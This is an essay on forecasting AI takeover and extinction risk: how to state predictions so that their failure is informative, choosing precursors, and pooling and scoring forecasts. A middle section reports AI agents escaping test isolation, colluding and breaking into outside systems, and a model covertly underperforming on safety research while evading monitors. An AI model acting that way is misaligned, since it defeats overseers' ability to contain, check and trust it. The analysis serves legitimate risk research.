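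The record of repairs is evidence for the view that people will correct dangerous AI systems in time. But people can correct only the faults they notice, so the argument depends on their noticing that a system is dangerous while it is still weak enough to control.

### The forecasts now running

Several people have given dates since September 2026. On 9 September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed and added his own figure. The next day Marcus published the opposite forecast. Christiano gave his three-year warning in Toronto in November, then gave a one-year figure in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

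| Forecaster | Event | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" | November 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" | November 2029 |
| Coxon | Everyone dies | "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | About 2030 |
| Marcus | Everyone dies | "not going to kill all humans by 2030" | 2030 |
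| Hubinger | Everyone dies | "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" | September 2036 |

Christiano's forecast differs from the others because a takeover would fulfil it even if most people survived, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many would die. A takeover that left most people alive would not prove Marcus wrong, because his main objection is to the prediction of extinction. Marcus accepts that superintelligent machines will presumably arrive one day, but he has never seen a convincing account of how they would kill every human.

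Coxon's sentence is the hardest to check. It describes what other people believe and uses the word "could" without a probability, so humanity's survival to 2031 would not contradict it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, likewise writes that extinction "could happen in the next few years". The deadline is also vague. Marcus summarises a television interview in which Coxon said the human species might not be here in five years, which would mean September 2031.

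NDTV reports that Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors. A year without a takeover, in which nobody builds such a system, is therefore close to what he predicts.

Christiano's takeover forecasts are conditional. Wells reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and that he hopes governments will slow it down. Christiano also told Patel that the one-year risk is well above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. If companies slow down sharply and no takeover happens, his coin-flip estimate will not have been tested.

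Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. If they agree, his warning will be harder to test, because the pause could be the reason no takeover happens.

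Some critics think nobody should put a probability on AI takeover. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that journalists who hear "10%" from a senior scientist assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions by AI. Marcus adds that people who understand AI may not understand war, and that most of these scenarios involve a war of some kind. Both points are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement, but they apply equally to an estimate of 0.1% and to Marcus's own flat denial. Saying only that AI "could" take over would avoid the false precision, but it would also leave nothing to check afterwards.

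### "90 percent right"

Mueller expects forecasters who put the risk at 10% to claim after ten uneventful years that they were "90 percent right". If they do, they will be misreading their own forecasts. By the same reckoning, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% would have been 99.9% right, and so would have done better.

The sceptic gave a 99.9% chance of a decade without an AI takeover, and the 10% forecaster gave 90%, so one such decade favours the sceptic by only about 1.1 to 1. A reader who initially trusted both equally would then give 53% credence to the sceptic's forecast and 47% to the other. It would take about 22 such decades, each with new forecasts at the same probabilities, to favour the sceptic by ten to one.

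Mueller is right that a decade without an AI takeover is at most weak evidence against these forecasters, but the same would be true of any honest warning about something unlikely. Mueller does not mention that it is also at most weak evidence for the sceptic's view.

Christiano's forecasts are easier to test because they give higher risks and shorter deadlines. The comparison here is with a sceptic who says 1% in each case:

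| Christiano's forecast | Chance of no takeover if he is right | Ratio in the sceptic's favour if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in one year | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| "High risk" in three years, read as 30% | 70% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Coin flip in three years at full speed | 50% | 2.0 to 1 |

The second row depends on what "high risk" means. Wells reports that Christiano found this hard to say, and 30% is only one possible reading. If it means 50%, a reader who began with equal credence in both views would still give Christiano's view 34% after three years at full speed without a takeover. That is a real drop, but it would not settle the question. On the same reading, a takeover would favour his view by 50 to 1.

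In the first year, the arrival of superintelligence, a precursor to takeover, is a somewhat better test than takeover itself. Christiano told Patel that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If companies keep racing and it has not arrived by November 2027, that favours someone who gave it a 1% chance over Christiano by about 1.5 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 from the absence of a takeover.

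If a takeover requires superintelligence, then a takeover risk well above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence, if it arrives, has a well above 30% chance of escaping control. A year or two of living safely alongside such a system would be far more direct evidence against that estimate than the absence of a takeover in 2026.

### What AI agents did in 2026

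Christiano thinks some precursors have already appeared. He said in Toronto that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". According to Constantin, one thing that changed his mind was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence that AI is becoming very capable, but they don't help much in predicting whether it will turn on people. How AI systems behaved when they had a chance to break the rules is more relevant to that question.

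In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic described four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

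OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research into making AI more capable. An earlier model had shown almost no gap.

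People with very different views can claim to have expected some of this. Sabien, who defends the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, writes that MIRI's predictions about how machines would misbehave at the current level, including deception and hacking, are coming true. But in November 2025, Barnett and colleagues listed reward hacking, in which a system games its own grading, among the most plausible future risks. A theory deserves more credit for predicting break-ins during tests than for predicting misbehaviour in general, and neither group seems to have predicted anything that specific.

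At least four readings fit part of the evidence:

| Reading | What supports it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The systems have goals of their own and resist limits | Hundreds of agents ignored their isolation and worked together | Why they mostly wanted to know about scoring |
| Training rewards high scores, however a system gets them | The agents looked for the scoring method | Why a model would do worse on safety research and lower its score |
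| The systems misjudged where they were | Anthropic's models had instructions saying it was a simulation | Why they discounted evidence that it was not |
| People designed the tests badly | A mistake connected Anthropic's models to the internet | Why the models carried on once they were out |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The second seems to best explain the OpenAI break-in, and the third and fourth explain much of what happened at Anthropic. None of them requires a system that aims to rule the world. But a system that will break into a company to learn its score is not under reliable control, whatever its motive, and a more capable system that behaved the same way could do more damage.

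The break-ins are therefore some evidence, as precursors, that a takeover is coming. A reader who thinks they had a 60% chance of happening by now if a takeover is coming, and a 40% chance if not, should raise a 10% probability of takeover to 14%. That is a bigger change than ten quiet years would justify in the dispute between 10% and 0.1%. The reader should also allow for the number of agents companies set to work on hacking tests, because we should expect more agents to produce more break-ins even if the agents themselves are no worse.

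The break-ins support Barnett and colleagues in another way, because the agents failed visibly while people could still investigate and correct them. We would expect this if AI passes through a long middle range.

### When a system hides what it does

The covert underperformance is harder to interpret. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI concedes that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. On that reading, the model had something like a conscience but acted on it badly. This is far from a plan to take over, but the model still hid what it was doing, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

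According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that no current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a better one as they become more capable. If those systems quietly do poor work on safety, people may wrongly believe they have a solution.

Any clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if a system can hide its misbehavior. Suppose that, before testing, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is dangerous. A dangerous system has an 80% chance of secretly misbehaving during a year of testing, and a safe one never does.

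| Share of secret misbehaviour that monitors catch | Chance of a clean year if the system is dangerous | Belief in danger after a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 11% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 84% | 26% |

A year in which monitors detect no misbehavior is strong evidence of safety if the monitors are good, but almost no evidence if they are poor. More capable systems are probably better at hiding misbehavior, so a clean record will be weaker evidence with each new model unless monitoring improves as fast.

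This argument is open to abuse, because anyone can explain away a clean record by saying that the systems must be hiding something. But a clean year never raises the belief above the 30% it started from, however poor the monitors are. Testers can also estimate the detection probability instead of guessing it, by slipping deliberate sabotage into ordinary work and counting how much of it the monitors catch. Planted sabotage is only as cunning as whoever plans it, so this estimate will probably be too high for a system that can outwit its testers.

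## How to state a prediction so that its failure is informative

If no AI takeover has happened by 2029, readers will have learned little about most current forecasts, because the forecasters gave low or vague probabilities and few of them named an event that should happen first. Naming such a precursor allows an earlier test, but if it is badly chosen, readers may learn little from its absence.

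### Choosing a precursor

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and is considering two precursors. The dramatic one has a 10% chance of happening, and seeing it would raise the forecast to 40%. The dull one has a 60% chance of happening, but seeing it would raise the forecast only to 15%.

Most people would choose the dramatic precursor, and it is the better alarm, but its absence is much less informative than the absence of the dull one. If 100 of 1,000 cases end in catastrophe, the forecast starts at 10%. The dramatic precursor appears in 100 cases, 40 of which end in catastrophe. The other 60 catastrophes are among the 900 cases without it, so its absence lowers the forecast only to 6.7%. The dull precursor appears in 600 cases, 90 of which end in catastrophe. The other 10 catastrophes are among the 400 cases without it, so its absence lowers the forecast to 2.5%.

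For a catastrophe C and a precursor E, conservation of expected evidence gives the general rule:

P(C | no E) = [P(C) − P(C | E) × P(E)] / [1 − P(E)]

The two precursors differ in how often they come before a catastrophe. The dramatic one does so 40% of the time, so a forecaster who doesn't see it can reasonably say that it was never very likely. The dull one does so 90% of the time. Its weakness is that it also appears in 57% of the cases without a catastrophe, which is why seeing it proves so little. A forecaster should look for a precursor that their own theory makes likely and rival theories make unlikely, like the third one here:

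| Precursor | Chance if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 40% | 7% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Dull | 90% | 57% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Distinctive | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |

### What a question is worth

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for good precursors by interviewing 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot. Most interviews worked through three successive dates, producing a chain of events and probabilities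 called a conditional tree.

The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. One is whether AI systems will take away people's ordinary rights in some country by 2030. Its rules list what would count, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

To compare questions, the team calculated each one's value of information, or how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast of extinction. Write U for extinction and C for the event in the question:

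VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D[q, p] = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

We can express the result as a percentage of the value of an answer that would settle U outright. This is about 11% for the dramatic precursor, 8% for the dull one and 45% for the distinctive one.

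So the dramatic precursor has the higher total value, although its absence is less informative. The formula adds what people would learn from seeing the event to what they would learn from not seeing it. The chance of seeing the event contributes 83% of the dramatic precursor's value, while the chance of not seeing it contributes 70% of the dull one's. Anyone who wants a failed prediction to be informative should therefore look at the value from not seeing the event as well as the total, because that value is almost three times as high for the dull precursor.

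Eight superforecasters rated how informative some of the interview questions were compared with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best interview question, about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

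Only eight people rated the questions, and all of them put the chance of extinction below 1%. A question's average rating often depended on one person who found it very informative, and for every question at least one rater expected to learn little or nothing. The ratings also record what people expect would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions start to resolve in 2030. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than more likely, ordinary ones, and suspected that their own technique had encouraged this. Large-scale deaths would certainly change a sceptic's mind, but they would happen too late to be useful as a warning.

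### Why 2030 will not settle the argument

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find questions that would bring two opposed groups closer together. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions that would resolve by 2030. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

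One of the best questions they found was whether METR, or a similar group, would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would worry more after a real demonstration. The worried group would worry less without one, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The question is therefore a fair test of both views, but a weak one, since the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%.

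The two groups disagreed much more about later decades. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. If so much of the dispute is about timing, reaching 2030 without such an outcome can't resolve it, and neither side should claim that it has.

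Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have found out something new. But if everyone waits for everyone else, the group can ignore evidence that each member would have acted on alone.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A warning can also fail because people listened to it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a published forecast could be correct if the people it described read it and reacted. Herbert Simon asked the same about election polls, which may lead voters to join the winning side or to support the underdog. If announcing a figure x leads to an outcome f(x), a correct public forecast needs an x for which f(x) = x. Both papers contain a proof that such an x exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and a small change in the announcement produces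 only a small change in the outcome.

Suppose a harm has a 40% chance of happening if nobody reacts, and each percentage point of announced risk prompts precautions that lower the actual risk by 0.6 of a point. A forecaster who announces 40% will cut the risk to 16% and look like an alarmist. Announcing 25% leaves the risk at 25%, so it is the only correct public forecast, but a forecaster who cares more about preventing the harm than about being right should announce 40%.

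If the reaction to a forecast is all or nothing, there may be no correct figure. Suppose the risk is 40% unless the government acts, it acts only on a forecast of 30% or more, and its action cuts the risk to 5%. Then any forecast below 30% is too low, because the risk stays at 40%, and any forecast of 30% or more is at least six times too high.

If a prediction might prompt the government to prevent the harm, a forecaster can make two forecasts, for example a 40% chance of harm if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. Publishing them may change whether the government acts, but shouldn't change either figure much. Imperial College made forecasts of this kind for Covid-19, and its projection of 510,000 deaths was the one that assumed no action.

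If a prediction is conditional, someone must be able to tell whether the condition held. Amodei's condition in 2023 was that companies and governments would not put "appropriate" guardrails in place, and people could easily disagree about which guardrails are appropriate. A forecaster could instead name the safeguard, the companies that must adopt it, the date, and an outside group to check. If the condition doesn't hold, the forecast is void, and the forecaster can't claim that it came true or that a disaster was prevented.

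Only one of the two conditions will come true, so the forecast for the other usually stays untested. People can sometimes test both forecasts by comparing places or products. For example, AI models with and without safeguards exist at the same time, so a forecast could give a figure for each.

Forecasts conditional on whether governments act can also mislead people about whether acting works, because governments are more likely to act when a danger looks serious. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be grave or slight, and acting halves the risk in either case, from 40% to 20% if it is grave and from 4% to 2% if it is slight. If governments act on 90% of grave dangers and 10% of slight ones, the chance of harm is about 18% when they act and 8% when they don't. Both figures are correct, but a careless reader would conclude that acting more than doubles the risk. The forecaster can avoid this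 by giving figures for the same danger with and without government action.

### Excuses after the event

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from experts on politics, and he later asked them about the ones that had failed. Few of the experts thought they had misunderstood anything. They said that only their timing was off, that the event had almost happened, or that an outside shock had got in the way. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that experts whose predictions had failed changed their views much less than their own earlier answers implied they should.

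Any of these excuses can be true. The ozone hole did reach its largest size years after the treaty meant to shrink it, for reasons that scientists understood. The trouble is that a forecaster who chooses the excuse afterwards can always find one, so it's better to write down beforehand how much room each excuse deserves:

| Excuse | What to write down beforehand |
|---|---|
| "I was just off on timing" | How much of the probability falls after the deadline |
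| "It almost happened" | What would count as a near miss |
| "The condition wasn't met" | Who will decide whether it was, and how |
| "Nobody could have foreseen what got in the way" | The chance of failing for a reason outside the theory |

For example, a forecaster might give a harm a 50% chance of occurring by 2030, a 30% chance of occurring later and a 20% chance of never occurring. If it hasn't occurred by 2030, the chance that it ever will drops from 80% to 60% (30 out of the remaining 50). The forecaster can fairly say that the harm is probably late, but must also acknowledge that drop.

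### A template

A forecast that people can learn from needs to state seven things: the event and how to measure it; the date or level of capability by which it should happen; its probability; any conditions the forecast depends on; the precursors to expect; how people would detect the harm; and what the forecaster will believe if the harm does not occur.

The table applies this to two statements from earlier sections, Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and Sacks's reassurance that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The details are invented, and neither speaker has endorsed them.

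| Entry | The warning | The reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Event and measure | Fewer than 5,000 people are alive, and AI was a direct cause | An AI system acting against its developer's instructions kills at least 1,000 people within a year |
| Date | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2030 |
| Probability | 10% | 2% |
| Condition | No binding limit on how capable new systems may be | The same |
| Expected precursor | By the end of 2028, outside auditors confirm that AI does all the research at a leading AI company (60% likely) | Until the end of 2028, at least three companies stay within six months of the leader on agreed tests (90% likely) |
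| Detection | Nobody would be left to confirm the event, but auditors can check the precursor | Companies must report such incidents, and accident investigators establish the cause |
| Belief if no harm has come by the end of 2028 | 2.5% without the precursor, 15% with it | 1.3% if the companies have stayed close, 8% if one has pulled ahead |

The last row ignores the small chance of harm before 2029. It uses the dull precursor's figures for the warning because many optimists also expect research without human help. Seeing it would therefore add little to the worry, but it is hard to believe that AI will kill everybody by 2030 without expecting such research first. The reassurance also has a precursor, taken from Sacks's remark that no company had raced ahead of the others. The template requires one because people who say that nothing will go wrong seldom name a sign that would worry them.

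As written, the forecasts concern different events, so both could turn out well or both badly. The outcome would test one against the other if both people gave a probability for the same event. For example, the worried forecaster might give the 1,000 deaths a 30% chance while the sceptic keeps to 2%. If the deaths have not happened by the end of 2030, the result favours the sceptic by 1.4 to 1. If they have, it favours the worried forecaster by 15 to 1.

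For a threshold risk, a level of capability is a better deadline than a date, which may pass before any system reaches the threshold. But a forecaster who gives only a level can keep waiting for the harm indefinitely after a system reaches it. A combination such as "within two years of the first system that can run a company unaided" avoids both problems, provided the forecaster specifies how to recognise that system.

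### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The group behind the scenario *AI 2027* has made a serious attempt to check its own predictions. The scenario described how AI would progress from 2025 through 2027, with figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the figures for 2025 with what had happened. It concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the scenario's descriptions were on track. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. The best score on a well-known programming test was predicted to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it had risen only from 72% to 74.5%.

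The figure of 65% depends on choices that the authors made afterwards. They averaged within categories first, because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason is good, and the choice made them look worse, but a critic with different motives could have picked the other method just as easily. The length of programming task that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace in their model, but at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start. AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that this had arguably made the grading too harsh.

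The authors calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. They also warned that by the end of 2026 they probably wouldn't be highly confident whether a take-off would begin in 2027. Publishing that warning in advance is useful because it stops both sides from making too much of what happens in 2026.

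During 2025 they also moved their expected dates later. Then, early in 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought his median date for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026). The tracker, an outsider's project, counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind schedule, and nine as not yet testable. It called the other 13 "emerging", a label under which a prediction neither succeeds nor fails. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, handles this better because it states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

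Still, this grading tests how fast AI is improving and gives little evidence about whether it will kill anyone, because the scenario's dark ending and its happier one share the same story up to 2026. The scenario also gave no probability for each step, so a missed step lets us estimate the speed of progress but not calculate a likelihood ratio between the scenario's theory and a rival one.

### Pooling many forecasts

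A single 10% forecast that doesn't come true is very weak evidence against the forecaster, but ten together are stronger evidence. If ten independent harms each have a 10% chance of arriving, the chance that none arrives is 35%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 99%. A reader who initially thought the two sets of forecasts equally likely to be right should, after none of the ten harms arrives, give the higher set a 26% chance of being right. If exactly one had arrived, the odds would be about 39 to 1 in favour of the higher set.

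This works only if the harms are independent, and harms from AI may not be. Suppose all ten require superintelligence, which has a 20% chance of arriving in time, and each then has a 50% chance of happening. Each harm still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that none arrives is now 80%, because none can happen without superintelligence. Ten failures then lower the reader's confidence in the higher set only to 45%. The pool must also include every forecast the person made, or the critic and the defender will each pick the ones that support their case.

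The largest pool so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much.

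By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, both groups had underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. On three other tests of AI, specialists had given the actual results 2 to 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters had. Multiplied together, the four ratios come to more than 60 to 1 in the specialists' favour. That figure is too high because all four results reflect the same burst of progress, but the specialists clearly did better on this subject.

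Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100, so the results so far give little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Anyone who always says no will score well on a pool of mostly such questions. Measuring skill requires many questions about events that informed people consider about as likely as not.

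### Does a number claim too much?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability can hide how little someone knows. Someone who sees only three faces of a six-sided die, one marked with a star and two blank, might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But those faces guarantee only one star among the six and allow as many as four. Lohn calls these figures the belief (1/6) and the plausibility (4/6), and would like AI experts to give both.

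Two experts can both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. One may have strong evidence that adds up to 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against. The other may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, and get 25% by dividing 0.1 by the combined 0.4. A politician would want to know how much evidence was behind the estimate.

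Lohn is right that they should say so, but the second expert's range runs from 0.1% to 99.7%, and hardly any event could count against it, so forecasters still need to give a probability. Ignorance also shows in how far someone would change their estimate after seeing new evidence. A person who had seen all six faces of the die, two of them with stars, would also say one in three, and would still say it after ten rolls without a star. The person who had seen only three faces should by then suspect that the hidden ones are blank. The template's last entry therefore reveals some of what Lohn wants to know, and forecasters can add the belief and plausibility beside the probability.

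### Can forecasters game it?

A forecaster can pad a record with safe predictions. *AI 2027* got one passage right that its authors admit was "an easy one", because it was already true at publication. The best protection is to have an opponent assign a probability to the same event. If both say 90%, the event tests neither of them, and nobody needs to count it.

Forecasters may also misstate their probabilities to look good. Scoring rules can discourage this. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so scores are negative and those nearer zero are better. Someone who believes a harm has a 10% chance expects a score of −0.33 for reporting 10% and −0.47 for reporting 1%.

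Scoring doesn't work for forecasts of extinction. They can only be scored if humanity survives, and in that case the lower forecast always scores better. A forecaster who cared only about their score would say zero, whatever they believed. Any future ranking of AI forecasters will therefore favour reassuring forecasts, unless it leaves out extinction and scores its precursors instead.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest another way to score forecasts before the outcome is known. Two separate teams of forecasters with good records each predict the other team's median answer, so they can be scored within days, even on a question about 2100. The researchers hope that each team's best strategy will be to look for the true answer, since the other team should be doing the same. But two teams that share a mistake would both score well, and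 the researchers themselves treat such scores as an imperfect substitute for real outcomes.

In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. This hints that some people are bolder when nobody can check their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence once they are less likely to be embarrassed. It also fits people who sincerely believe the danger will come late, so it is weak evidence of bad faith.

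Once a developer knows which test result counts as a warning sign, it can train its models not to produce that result, and a clean result is then weaker evidence of safety. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret.

### Harms with no precursors

The template is hardest to apply to a harm that gives no warning, such as a takeover by an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. A commenter on a repost of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complains that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes seriously wrong.

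Even so, such a system must first become capable enough to take over. A forecaster who can't say what bad behaviour to expect can still list the abilities a takeover would require and say when they should appear.

Several weak signs can replace one strong one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out that questions that can be settled soon are often of doubtful relevance, while those that clearly matter may take decades to settle. They recommend clusters of early signs, each closely linked to the long-run outcome and only loosely to the other signs. Suppose three independent signs each have a 70% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. The absence of one sign lowers a 10% forecast only to 6.3%, but the absence of all three lowers it to 2.3%.

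For a few dangers, such as a collapse of the quantum vacuum, there may be nothing to look for, and the forecaster should write "none" in that entry. Neither critics nor the forecaster could fairly cite a quiet decade as evidence for or against such a forecast, so readers would have to judge the danger entirely on the argument for it.
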